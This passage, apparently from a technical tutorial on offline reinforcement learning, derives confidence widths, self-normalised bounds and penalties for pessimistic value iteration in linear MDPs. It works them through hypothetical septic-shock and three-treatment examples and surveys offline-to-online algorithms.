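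An online learner has to act before the log is complete, so it needs a different version of this sum. It measures the width of each new record with a matrix that contains only the earlier records, which gives early records more weight. With λ = 1, n visits to one table entry contribute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows like log n, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the sequential sum by 2d log(1 + K/d). For the septic-shock log, this bound is about 429 instead of 50. Analysts of linear bandits call the result the *elliptical potential lemma*, and *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends it to starting matrices close to zero, which here would mean a very small λ.

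### The Bayesian reading

The width can also be interpreted as a standard deviation. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, with prior covariance I/λ and noise variance 1, the weights have posterior covariance Λ⁻¹. This is because precisions (inverse covariances) add for Gaussians, and the prior precision λI plus the data precision Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ is Λ.

Under this posterior, the prediction φᵀw has mean φᵀŵ and variance φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, so the width is its standard deviation. The confidence ellipsoid is the region of highest posterior density. With two features and β = 2, it contains 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent, of the posterior probability.

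The unit of measurement is wrong for real targets, though. At the first of six steps, a target can lie between 0 and 6, with a standard deviation as high as 3. The multiplier β has to make up for this, and it scales every width by the same factor.

The same model tells us how much we would learn from one more patient. The *information gain* from observing a new target at features φ is the mutual information between that target and the weights, given the log:

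½ log( det(Λ + φφᵀ) / det Λ ) = ½ log( 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ).

For small widths, the information gained from one more observation is close to half the squared width, as Jin and colleagues showed in 2020. In the example, one more patient in the second prototype would provide 0.38 bits, and one more equal mixture 0.13 bits. A large width therefore means that a single new observation would supply information the log lacks, which an offline learner cannot collect.

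The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to βᵈ/√(det Λ), so if β stays fixed, a new record reduces the logarithm of the volume by exactly the record's information gain. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also use the determinant to save computation in the online setting. Their algorithm chooses a new action only when det Λ has doubled, which corresponds to an information gain of half a bit and happens on the order of log t times over t rounds.

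### What the width leaves out

Λ depends on the logged features but not on rewards or next states, so a hospital could compute the widths from charted states and treatments before looking at any outcomes, and find out which decisions its records could help to judge. But the widths also ignore how noisy the outcomes are. In the example, transitions 1 and 2 have the same features and targets of 3.2 and 2.8, while transitions 3 and 4 share features and have targets of 1.4 and 2.6. The second gap is three times the first, yet swapping the two gaps would leave every width unchanged. A later section covers methods that weight transitions by their variance.

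The width at step h also covers the error of only one regression. It bounds the distance between φᵀŵ and the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁, whether or not V̂ₕ₊₁ is accurate. Suppose many patients were in a certain state at step 3 and received the same treatment, but there is little data about what to do next. The width at step 3 will be small even if V̂₄ is far too high. The learner has to correct V̂₄ when it fits step 4, before the error enters the targets for step 3.

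Most seriously, the width assumes that the linear model is correct. If a log contains 1,000 pure cases of each prototype, with true backups of 2.9 and 1.2, linearity implies that an equal mixture is worth 2.05. But suppose the two conditions make each other worse, and a patient with both is really worth only 1.0. The width for the mixture is 0.022, so the prediction is wrong by about 47 widths. More pure cases would shrink the width without reducing the error. Adding mixed patients to the log would reveal the poor fit in the residuals, but it would also shrink the width.

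If the true process is only approximately linear, β has to be increased to cover the extra error. Jin and colleagues add a term proportional to the size of the mismatch and to √K, which offsets the narrowing of the widths as the log grows. The analyst has to know or assume the size of the mismatch, because Λ does not depend on it.

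## How large the confidence radius has to be

The confidence ellipsoid contains the true weights w only if β is at least √((w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ)). This distance depends on the unknown w, so β has to come from an upper bound on the distance. The estimate differs from w because the ridge term pulls ŵ towards zero and the targets are noisy.

### Shrinkage and noise

Let z = Σᵢφᵢεᵢ be the sum of the target errors, each multiplied by its feature vector. The earlier decomposition of ŵ then gives, for any features φ,

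φᵀ(w − ŵ) = λφᵀΛ⁻¹w − φᵀΛ⁻¹z.

Jin and colleagues (2020) bound the two terms separately and use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality each time to pull out the width. For the shrinkage term,

λ|φᵀΛ⁻¹w| ≤ λ√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w) × width ≤ √λ‖w‖ × width.

The second inequality holds because every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ. In a linear MDP, ‖w‖ ≤ √d + (H − 1)√d = H√d, because V̂ is at most H − 1. The bias is therefore at most H√(dλ) times the width, as stated earlier.

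The noise term is at most √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) times the width, so a valid radius is H√(dλ) plus any number that √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) is unlikely to exceed.

In the log of four transitions, the target errors are 0.3, −0.1, −0.65 and 0.55, which gives z = (0.15, −0.05) and a noise term √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) = 0.1. The shrinkage term, λ√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w), is 1.68, so shrinkage accounts for nearly all of the 1.64 distance between ŵ and w. The noise term is small because the positive and negative errors happened to almost cancel. Independent errors of the same size would typically contribute about 0.45.

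The shrinkage bound √λ‖w‖ is loose even here, at 3.14, almost twice the true 1.68. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) calls this kind of bound trivial and notes that it can improve if the true weights suit the data. For instance, if w points mostly along directions with large eigenvalues, λ√(wᵀΛ⁻¹w) is far below √λ‖w‖. But the analyst would have to assume this about w, because they can't check it from the log in directions with little data.

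### The noise bound for a fixed value function

Suppose again that V̂ is a fixed function. If the features were fixed too and the errors were independent with variance σ², the expected value of zᵀΛ⁻¹z would be σ² times the sum of the squared widths over the logged data. That sum is at most d, so √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) is typically no larger than about σ√d.

To bound it with high probability, we need to know that large errors are rare. A random error ε with mean zero is *σ-sub-Gaussian* if

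E[ exp(ηε) ] ≤ exp(η²σ²/2) for every real number η.

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition means the tails of ε are no heavier than that Gaussian's. A mean-zero error confined to an interval of length L is L/2-sub-Gaussian by Hoeffding's lemma. Bellman targets lie between 0 and H, so σ = H/2 is enough. Jin and colleagues use the simpler σ = H, which makes the noise part of their radius twice as large as necessary.

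The standard result is the *self-normalised bound* of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) ≤ σ√( log det(Λ/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) ).

"Self-normalised" refers to dividing the accumulated noise by a matrix built from the same features. If the true weights have length at most S, adding the shrinkage bound gives the radius

β = σ√( log det(Λ/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) ) + √λ·S.

An analyst can calculate the determinant from the logged data or, before seeing the data, use the bound log det(Λ/λ) ≤ d log(1 + K/(dλ)). Substituting this bound gives the closed-form radius that *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) quotes for linear bandits. The noise part grows like σ√(d log K), only a logarithmic factor above the typical size.

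### Why clinicians may react to earlier results

If clinicians react to earlier results, the terms of z are not independent, so the calculation of the average above fails. The proof of the self-normalised bound has to allow for this dependence.

*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes a short version of the proof, which goes through the log one record at a time. Pick any vector ν of d numbers, and after k records compute

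Mₖ(ν) = exp( νᵀzₖ/σ − ½ Σᵢ≤ₖ (νᵀφᵢ)² ),

where zₖ is the sum of the first k terms of z. This quantity starts at 1. Record k multiplies it by exp( νᵀφₖεₖ/σ ) and by exp( −½(νᵀφₖ)² ). By the time the outcome of record k occurs, φₖ is a known vector, so the sub-Gaussian condition applies with η = νᵀφₖ/σ. It says that the first factor averages at most exp( ½(νᵀφₖ)² ), which the second factor cancels. The mean of Mₖ(ν) therefore never rises above 1, however the clinicians chose φₖ.

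The vector ν that would make M largest depends on z, so nobody can choose it in advance. The proof instead averages M over all ν, weighted by a Gaussian with covariance I/λ. The average after the whole log is

√(λᵈ/det Λ) · exp( zᵀΛ⁻¹z / (2σ²) ),

and its mean is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the self-normalised bound. The averaging is what brings in the log-determinant, which equals twice the information gain of the whole log.

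The argument requires only that each error in the log has mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, given the past and the current features. Compliance makes the mean zero, and bounded targets make the tails sub-Gaussian.

### When the next-step values come from the same log

The derivation above assumes a fixed V̂. When H = 1, there is no next step, so V̂ is zero and the radius needs no correction. With more steps, V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the same logged data as the errors εᵢ, so the errors may no longer have mean zero.

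An extreme tabular example shows how large the error can be. 100 patients start in the same state, receive the same treatment and move to 100 different states, out of 1,000 equally likely ones. Every next state yields a reward of exactly 1 at the last step. With λ = 1 and no penalty, the fit for the last step gives each visited state the value 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and each unvisited state the value 0. The true average of V̂ over next states is then 0.05. But all 100 targets contain the visited states' value of 0.5, so every error is +0.45, and averaging over patients doesn't reduce it.

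The self-normalised bound allows features to depend on the past, but here V̂ depends on the states the patients moved to after step h, and the bound is supposed to control the noise in those same transitions.

### Covering the possible value functions with a grid

Jin and colleagues solve this by requiring the noise bound to hold for every function the algorithm could have produced as V̂. There are infinitely many of these functions, but a finite grid can approximate them all.

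Every candidate has the form

V(s) = maxₐ { φ(s,a)ᵀu − √( φ(s,a)ᵀAφ(s,a) ) }, truncated to the possible range,

where u is a vector of d weights and A = β²Λ⁻¹ is a d × d matrix. If two candidates have similar u and A, their values are similar in every state. Neither the maximum over actions nor the truncation can increase the difference, so the grid need not grow with the number of actions or states. To approximate every candidate within ε, it is enough to place grid points for u at a spacing of ε/2 and for A at ε²/4. The square is there because A sits under a square root.

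Jin and colleagues take the count of grid points from their 2019 analysis of the online algorithm, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The logarithm of the number N of grid functions satisfies

log N ≤ d log(1 + 4R/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d·B²/(ε²λ)),

where R bounds the length of u and B bounds the penalty multiplier. The first term comes from the d entries of u and the second from the d² entries of A. Without the penalty the second term would vanish, so it is the correction for uncertainty that makes uncertainty harder to bound.

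For each of the N grid functions, which are fixed in advance, the self-normalised bound fails with probability at most δ. By a union bound, setting δ = ξ/(HN) makes it hold for all grid functions at all H steps with probability at least 1 − ξ. The fitted V̂ lies within ε of some grid function, so replacing one with the other changes each error by at most 2ε. Jin and colleagues choose ε = dH/K, which keeps the effect of this replacement within the order of the main term.

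In the radius, 2 log(1/δ) has become 2 log(HN/ξ), which is of order d² times a logarithm. It dominates log det(Λ/λ), which is only of order d log K. With σ = H and λ = 1, the final radius is

β = c·dH√( log(2dHK/ξ) ),

where c is a constant. A fixed value function would need only the order √d·H, so covering the candidates costs a further factor of about √d.

The derivation is slightly circular, because the grid must cover functions whose penalty already contains β. This causes no problem because B appears only inside a logarithm, but the constant c must be large enough that the β used to build the grid exceeds the β that the resulting bound requires.

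### Using separate patients for each step

*Data splitting* divides the K trajectories into H equal folds and fits each step on its own fold. V̂ₕ₊₁ then depends only on trajectories not used in the regression at step h, so we can treat it as fixed, and no grid is needed. Jin and colleagues use this method in the kernel version of their algorithm, where a grid could be enormous. For d features, it restores a radius of order √d·H, up to logarithms.

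The data split assigns the first K/H trajectories to the last step, the next K/H to the step before it, and so on. This order is useful when clinicians learn over time, because each regression then uses later patients than those used to estimate its V̂.

Splitting leaves each regression only K/H trajectories, which increases the widths by a factor of √H in well-covered directions. The penalty is the product of radius and width, so splitting multiplies it by √(H/d) compared with the grid argument. Ignoring constants and logarithms, splitting therefore reduces the penalty when H is smaller than d. For the septic-shock log, with 6 steps and 50 features, each fold has about 601 patients and the ratio is √(6/50), or about 0.35. With 50 features and daily decisions over a year, splitting would make the penalty about 2.7 times as large.

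Online algorithms can avoid the extra √d without discarding data. He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, reach a radius of order √d by weighting transitions by their estimated variance and focusing the analysis on the true optimal value function, which is fixed. Their algorithm also keeps a second, pessimistic estimate of the values, for which it still uses a much larger radius, of order √(d³H²) according to Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. A later section describes how the same idea works offline.

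### Whether newer inequalities give a smaller radius

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 re-examine the self-normalised bound, and the main result is that its order can't be improved in general. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies kernel regression, where log det(Λ/λ) can grow like a power of K. It constructs a kernel and a rule for choosing each new observation based on earlier results. With these, the error at a point fixed in advance reaches the order of √λ·S + σ√(log det(Λ/λ)) widths with probability at least 6/11, where the determinant is the largest that any choice of observations could give. The standard radius is therefore correct up to a constant factor for this kernel. It is still unknown whether a smaller radius is valid for the popular Matérn and squared exponential kernels.

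When the number of features is finite, Hu and Simchi-Levi cite a lower bound of order √(d log K) for linear regression, proved by Khamaru and colleagues (2023). An offline learner can't count on a better rate when its data were collected adaptively.

Their paper also shows that a smaller multiplier is enough when the features are independent of the noise. Under suitable conditions on the kernel, the multiplier needed to bound the error at a single point then grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Hu and Simchi-Levi call such data "offline", which can mislead readers from reinforcement learning. A hospital log is offline in the reinforcement learning sense because nobody can add to it, but if the clinicians reacted to earlier results, its features depend on the noise and it counts as "online" in Hu and Simchi-Levi's sense. A log from one unchanging behaviour policy with independent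 patients does count as "offline" in their sense, for a fixed V̂.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, ask whether the bound needs λ. Without λ, the ratio of noise to features does not depend on the units of measurement. They prove that with one feature, this ratio has a bound that is also independent of the units and grows like log K, but that with two or more features, no useful bound of this kind holds for every way of choosing the features.

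A bound without the log-determinant still holds under a *smoothness* condition, which limits how concentrated the distribution of the next feature vector, given the past, can be relative to some fixed distribution. Hospital data can plausibly meet this condition. If patients arrive independently from a stable population and there are two treatments, no prescribing rule can make any combination of first-period state and treatment more than twice as likely as it would be if a coin flip chose the treatment. By the sixth period the factor could be as high as 2⁶ = 64, because earlier treatments also affect the state.

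Other work reduces σ or relaxes the condition on the noise. Setting σ = H allows for targets that vary across the whole range, while Bernstein-type inequalities use the variance of the noise. *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (2024) criticises earlier versions for loose constants and unnecessary logarithms. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) derives ellipsoids that scale with the variance for logistic regression with binary outcomes. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) gives ellipsoids for ridge regression with noise that is not sub-Gaussian, which is useful when rewards are unbounded.

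None of these inequalities alone removes the factor of √d that comes from the grid. Each bounds the noise for one function at a time, and the grid argument is needed because the function is not known in advance.

### From theory to a usable number

In the published formula, c is given only as an absolute constant. The proof requires 36 + 8 log(64c²) ≤ c²/4, and the smallest c that satisfies this is about 22. The constant in the data-splitting version has no published value either, but the self-normalised bound has explicit constants, so we can compute radii from it directly.

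The table gives confidence radii for the septic-shock log (d = 50, K = 3,608, H = 6), with λ = 1, σ = H and a total failure probability of 0.05 split equally among the six steps. Each radius includes a shrinkage term of H√d ≈ 42, except the last, which comes from the published formula.

| What the error bar must cover | Radius β |
|---|---|
| One prediction; V̂ fixed, features independent of the noise | 62 |
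| All predictions; V̂ fixed, clinicians may adapt | 132 |
| All predictions; separate fold of 601 patients for each step | 113 |
| All predictions; V̂ from the same log, grid spacing 0.01 | about 2,300 |
| The same, by Jin and colleagues' formula with c = 22 | about 27,700 |

The radius for a single fold is slightly smaller than for the full log because log det(Λ/λ) is smaller with fewer patients, but the widths are larger. The grid raises the radius from 132 to 2,300. Because the error bar is β/√m, where m is the effective number of observations, multiplying β by 17 has the same effect as discarding all but one in about 300 observations. The radius in the last row is another 12 times larger, mainly because of rounding up in the proof to get a clean formula.

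Even the smallest radius is too large to be useful here. The average width on this log is at most 0.12, and if it is close to that, a radius of 62 gives an error bar of about 7 for a value that can't exceed 6. With data splitting, the average width in a fold can be as high as 0.29, which would give an error bar of about 33. The calculations are valid, but the guarantees don't usefully bound the error on a log of this size. They are more informative about how the error scales with d, H and K.

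In practice, analysts therefore treat β as a tuning parameter. One option is to replace σ = H with the standard deviation of the regression residuals and start with a multiplier of 2 or 3, as for an ordinary confidence interval. This roughly matches the Gaussian model of the previous sections. However, it drops the allowances for shrinkage, adaptive clinicians and the dependence of V̂ on the log, so the proof no longer applies.

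Ben Yahmed and colleagues provide some evidence from online linear bandits that a radius can work even when it is too small to be valid. They study LinUCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, and replace β with an arbitrary fixed number α > 0. If the set of actions has a smoothly curved boundary, as a ball does, the average loss per round still goes to zero. In their experiments on a ball, this happened even when the ellipsoid excluded the true weights in most rounds. But on a two-dimensional polygon, any sufficiently small α leads, with constant probability, to a total loss that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

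The positive result is a weak argument for small radii offline, because it relies on the algorithm collecting new data, which an offline learner cannot do. The curvature makes the algorithm try slightly different actions as its estimates change, so it collects data in every direction and corrects its errors.

Choosing β from the log is also difficult. A hospital can't try a policy for each candidate β on patients and keep the best, as an analyst could in a simulator, so it has to estimate each policy's value from held-out records. These estimates are least reliable for the policies that a small β produces, because those policies depart from what clinicians did. Picking the β with the highest estimated value can therefore reintroduce the bias that the penalty was meant to remove. One safeguard is to compare the policies by lower confidence bounds on their values.

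## Subtracting the penalty in pessimistic value iteration

The ridge weights, the width and the confidence radius β together give a lower bound on any Q-value. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds a policy from these lower bounds. It subtracts β times the width from every estimate before comparing actions.

### One pass from the last step to the first

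No reward follows step H, so PEVI starts with V̂ = 0 at step H + 1. It then works backwards through h = H, H − 1, …, 1 and does the following at each step:

1. Build the covariance matrix Λ = Σφφᵀ + λI from the transitions logged at step h.
2. Fit the ridge weights ŵ to the Bellman targets r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′).
3. Compute the penalty Γ(s,a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).
4. Subtract it from the estimate, which gives φᵀŵ − Γ(s,a).
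5. Clip the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1 and call it Q̂ₕ(s,a).
6. Let the policy at step h choose the action with the highest Q̂ₕ(s,a).
7. Set V̂ₕ(s) to that highest value and use it in the targets for step h − 1.

Lines 3 to 7 define functions, which PEVI evaluates only at the logged next states and later in whatever state a new patient presents.

Only lines 1 to 3 depend on the linear model. Jin and colleagues also state a general version that accepts any estimate of the Bellman backup and any function Γ that, with high probability, bounds the estimate's error for all states, actions and steps simultaneously. They call Γ an *uncertainty quantifier*. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the linear version as the offline part of a method for logs with incomplete reward labels. The paper's version discounts future rewards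 by a factor γ per step instead of stopping at step H, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H in the radius, and it pools all transitions in a single matrix.

The penalty makes the function that PEVI passes back nonlinear in φ, so the method needs the backup of every function to be linear, not only the backups of linear functions. Jiang and Xie show that this requirement is equivalent to the linear MDP assumption. They also correct Yang and Wang's equivalence, mentioned in the first section, which assumed only that backups of linear Q-functions are linear. That weaker condition can hold even when the MDP is not linear. Suppose all rewards are zero and the features record only which action the clinician took. Every linear Q-function then gives all states the same value, so its backup is a constant, which is linear in these features, however complicated the transition probabilities are.

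### How caution at a late step reaches earlier ones

In the earlier decision at step 5, vasopressin had a higher value than waiting (1.35 against 1.30). Its immediate reward was lower (0.6 against 0.7), but the patient was more likely to be stable at step 6 (0.7 against 0.4).

Now suppose the log contains few stable patients at step 6, so the penalty there is 0.25 for stable patients and 0.05 for unstable ones. The values passed back are 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. The drug is then worth 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 1.16, and waiting is worth 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 1.17. Waiting now has the higher value, although PEVI hasn't yet subtracted a penalty at step 5. The drug's earlier advantage came from leading more often to the stable state, whose value is estimated from few patients.

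Leaving aside clipping and estimation error, PEVI does the same calculation as ordinary value iteration with Γ(s,a) subtracted from the reward at every visit to (s,a). If a plan passes through several state-action pairs that the data covers poorly, their penalties add up in the value at step 1.

The fees also keep the estimates on the safe side all the way back. Jiang and Xie prove this by induction from the last step. Assume that every error bar holds, and that V̂ₕ₊₁ is nowhere above the value that the learned policy really achieves from step h + 1. Then

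Q̂ₕ(s,a) ≤ E[ r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) | s,a ] ≤ the learned policy's true Q-value at (s,a).

The first inequality holds because the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error. The second holds because averaging a lower function gives a lower average. Taking the maximum in lines 6 and 7 extends the bound to V̂ₕ. Both values are zero at step H + 1, which gives the base case of the induction.

Replacing a negative value estimate with 0 keeps it a valid lower bound, because rewards are never negative. Clipping also keeps every target between 0 and H, which the noise bound behind β requires. If every action in a state has a clipped value of 0, the algorithm treats the state as if no further reward would follow, so the policy steers away from it at earlier steps where it has an alternative.

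### Three treatments and one decision

In a hypothetical one-step example (H = 1), a clinician can give drug A alone, a combination of A and B at 0.8 and 0.6 of their full doses, or drug B alone. The two features are the doses, and in the linear model the drugs' effects add up. The log has 83 patients on A with a mean reward of 0.3, 25 on the combination with a mean reward of 0.72, and none on B alone.

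With λ = 1, the entries of Λ are

- 83 + 25 × 0.64 + 1 = 100 for A,
- 25 × 0.36 + 1 = 10 for B,
- 25 × 0.48 = 12 off the diagonal.

The determinant of Λ is 100 × 10 − 12² = 856, so Λ⁻¹ has rows (10, −12)/856 and (−12, 100)/856. There is no next state, so the targets are the rewards, and Σφr = (24.9 + 14.4, 10.8) = (39.3, 10.8). Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives ŵ = (0.308, 0.711). The squared widths are 10/856 for A, 30.88/856 for the combination and 100/856 for B. The table shows the penalised and clipped values for three choices of β.

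| Treatment | φ | Records | Estimate | Width | β = 1 | β = 2.785 | β = 6.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 0) | 83 | 0.308 | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Combination | (0.8, 0.6) | 25 | 0.673 | 0.190 | 0.483 | 0.144 | 0 |
| B alone | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.711 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0 | 0 |

A greedy learner would choose B alone, which no patient has received. The estimate for B has some basis, because the combination did much better than A and the linear model attributes the difference to B. The effective number of observations for B alone is 856/100 = 8.56, of which λ contributes 1, so the log provides about as much information about B as 7.6 patients on B alone would have. But this information depends entirely on the assumption that the effects are additive.

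At β = 1 the combination has the highest lower bound, 0.483. It keeps the highest bound for every β between about 0.25, below which B alone has a higher one, and 3.54, where the combination's bound reaches 0. The decision is therefore the same over a more than tenfold range of the radius β.

The squared widths of the logged records add up to 83 × 0.0117 + 25 × 0.0361 = 1.87, which is below d = 2, as the trace identity requires. The difference of 0.13 is λ times the trace of Λ⁻¹, or 110/856, so it would disappear if λ went to 0. The sum doesn't include the width for B alone because nobody in the log received B alone.

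The combination may not be the best treatment. If the two observed means were exactly right, the linear model would make B alone worth 0.8, and choosing the combination would lose 0.08 per patient. Whether caution should take the form of a high lower bound is also open to debate. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising the worst-case value and minimising the worst-case regret are the same goal when the process is known but can lead to different policies when it is uncertain. (*Regret* here is the shortfall from the best policy.)

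In the example, within the ellipsoid for β = 1, B alone could beat the combination by up to 0.23, while the combination could beat B alone by up to 0.15. A learner that minimises its largest possible regret would therefore choose B alone. When only two actions are in contention, this rule always agrees with the plain estimate, because the ellipsoid is symmetric around ŵ. Maximising the lower bound protects against a bad outcome, while minimising regret protects against a missed opportunity. A hospital considering a treatment that no patient has received has good reason to use the lower bound, but the choice between the two rules can't be settled mathematically.

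### When the penalty exceeds every estimate

The other two columns use radii from the previous section's formulas. Rewards between 0 and 1 have σ = 0.5. If we assume that the true weights have length at most S = 1 and allow a failure probability of 0.05, the self-normalised bound gives

β = 0.5 × √(log 856 + 2 log 20) + 1 ≈ 2.785.

The combination still has the highest value, 0.144 against 0.007, and the value of B alone drops to 0. Jin and colleagues' formula for linear MDPs, with its constant c set to 1, gives 2√(log 8,640) ≈ 6.02, which makes all three values 0.

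At this point every action is a maximiser, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Many implementations return the first action in the list, which here would be A alone, the treatment with the lowest estimate. Without clipping, the values would be −0.34 for A, −0.47 for the combination and −1.35 for B, so the rule would choose A. For large enough β, the unclipped rule picks the action with the smallest width, regardless of its rewards. An analyst who expects ties should set a rule for them in advance, such as keeping current practice.

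More data would resolve the tie. With four times as many records and the same means, the combination's lower bound at the c = 1 radius would be 0.07, while the other two would stay at 0. Three times as many records wouldn't be enough. But c = 1 was chosen for convenience, and the proof requires c to be about 22. With that constant, resolving the tie would take a log roughly 2,500 times as large, with about 270,000 patients.

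On the septic-shock log, the published radius would in effect make all actions tie in every state. A feature vector of length 1 has a width of at least 1/√3,609 on this log, so its penalty would be at least 461.

### Adding the same quantity online

LSVI-UCB, the online algorithm that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, has the same covariance matrix, ridge fit and width. (The name stands for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds.) At each step it computes

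Qₕ(s,a) = min{ φᵀŵ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H }

and takes the action with the highest result. The sign is the most visible difference. The cap is also one-sided, since an upper bound on a non-negative value rarely needs raising to 0. The third difference is that LSVI-UCB refits all H steps before every new episode, using the transitions that its own earlier choices produced.

That last difference is why adding the bonus works online. With β = 1, the upper bounds in the example are 0.416 for A, 0.863 for the combination and 1.053 for B alone, which the cap reduces to 1. An online learner therefore tries B alone. After n trials, the squared width for B is 1/(8.56 + n), so the bonus shrinks with each trial. If every trial earned a reward of 0.5, the learner would give B alone to 33 patients and then switch to the combination. The combination would be worth about 0.54 under the linear model, so the learner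 would lose about 1.3 units of reward in total over the 33 trials.

An offline learner that added the width would choose B alone for the first patient and, with no new data to refit on, for every patient after that, losing 0.04 per patient. Subtracting the width avoids this loss, but the learner will then never discover that B alone is worth 0.8, if it is.

Chen and colleagues construct the penalty for VI-LCB, the tabular counterpart of PEVI, in the same way as the bonus for the online algorithm UCB-VI, but subtract it instead of adding it. Both algorithms need a bound on the error in the estimated average of the next value.

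### Keeping an upper and a lower bound

Many organisations with a log can also collect more data after they deploy a policy. Whether to subtract or add the penalty then depends on how long the policy will run. Sentenac (2025) studied this choice for bandits with finitely many actions in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. Subtracting the penalty gives a lower bound, which suits a short deployment because it competes with any policy that the log covers well. Adding it gives an upper bound, which suits a long deployment because the reward lost to exploring is spread over more rounds. Sentenac's algorithm performs nearly as well as the better of the two at any point, without knowing in advance how long the deployment will last.

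Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to linear rewards. Their algorithm, LinOtO, fits one least-squares estimate to the combined offline and online records and computes upper and lower bounds from the same ellipsoid. In each round, it uses an *exploration budget* to choose between the optimistic action, which has the highest upper bound, and the cautious action, which has the highest lower bound.

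The budget is the total guaranteed reward above a baseline, which is the cautious action's lower bound at the start minus a small slack. Before each round, LinOtO adds up the lower bounds of all the actions it has taken so far and of the optimistic candidate, then subtracts the baseline once for each round, including the current one. If the result is positive, it takes the optimistic action. Otherwise it takes the cautious one, which adds at least the slack to the budget.

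In the three-treatment example with β = 1, the combination is the cautious action and B alone is the optimistic one. Let the slack be 0.02, so that the baseline is 0.463. Giving the first patient B alone would make the budget 0.369 − 0.463 = −0.094, so LinOtO gives the combination instead. Each patient who receives the combination adds 0.02 to the budget. If the bounds didn't change, five such patients would add 0.1, which is more than the 0.094 shortfall, and the sixth would receive B alone. PEVI would keep giving the combination.

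The baseline is useful only if the cautious action is reasonably good. Chandak and colleagues use the trace identity to show that it is. Without a ridge term, the average width over m logged records is at most √(d/m). The cautious action has the highest lower bound, so its lower bound is at least the average lower bound over the log. Its true reward is therefore at most 2β√(d/m) below the log's average reward, provided the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

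LinOtO has two guarantees. Its total loss relative to the best action grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for the purely optimistic algorithm. Its loss per round relative to the log's average is at most of order √(1/m), ignoring d and logarithms. A larger slack strengthens the first guarantee by speeding up exploration, but it weakens the second.

In simulations with 100 actions and 20 features, Chandak and colleagues gave the algorithms a log of 100 records from ten suboptimal actions. Over 1,000 rounds, LinOtO stayed close to the cautious algorithm. Over 8,000 rounds, it began to explore, and its loss levelled off like that of the optimistic algorithm, while the cautious algorithm's loss kept growing linearly. When the log included the best action, the cautious algorithm found it at once and did best. The analysis assumes that the number of records for each action was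 fixed before collection, so it does not cover a log from clinicians who changed their practice as results came in.

For problems with several steps, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, start from a pretrained Q-function instead of the log. They first prove that even if this function is within ζH of the optimal Q-function everywhere, for a constant ζ below one half, in some linear MDPs a learner still needs on the order of H³d²/ε² online episodes to get within ε of the best policy. An algorithm without a pretrained function can match that number of episodes. The lower bound holds when ε is small relative to the pretrained function's error.

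They therefore assume that, at every state and action, the pretrained value is either exactly right or wrong by at least some gap g. Their algorithm, O2O-LSVI, runs two regressions backwards through the steps, one for an upper estimate and one for a lower estimate, and clips both estimates to the range from 0 to H − h + 1. If the whole interval between the two lies within g/2 of the pretrained value, then so does the true value, and the pretrained value must be correct because a wrong one would be off by at least g. In that case the algorithm uses the pretrained value. Otherwise it uses the upper estimate and explores.

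For example, suppose the pretrained value is 0.5 and g = 0.4. An interval from 0.35 to 0.62 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so O2O-LSVI uses 0.5. An interval from 0.35 to 0.75 extends above 0.7, so the algorithm uses 0.75 until more data narrows the interval.

The gain depends on g and on ρ, a bound on the probability that any policy meets a wrongly valued state and action at a given step. In a linear MDP, the guaranteed number of episodes is about min{ε/g + ρ, 1} times the number for LSVI-UCB, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1, g = 1 and ρ = 0.05, this factor is 15 per cent. In a controlled linear MDP, Li and Zhang measured a total loss 15.6 per cent lower than LSVI-UCB's.

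The gap assumption is strong, because a Q-function fitted to a finite log is almost never exactly right anywhere. Li and Zhang motivate it with an infinite log and a pessimistic estimate that is exact where the log has data and 0 elsewhere, much like PEVI's clipped values. Any positive lower bound on the rewards can then serve as g. For a pretrained function that misses this ideal by up to τ, the bound on total loss over K episodes gains a term of order HKτ, which is linear in K. The learner also has to know g.

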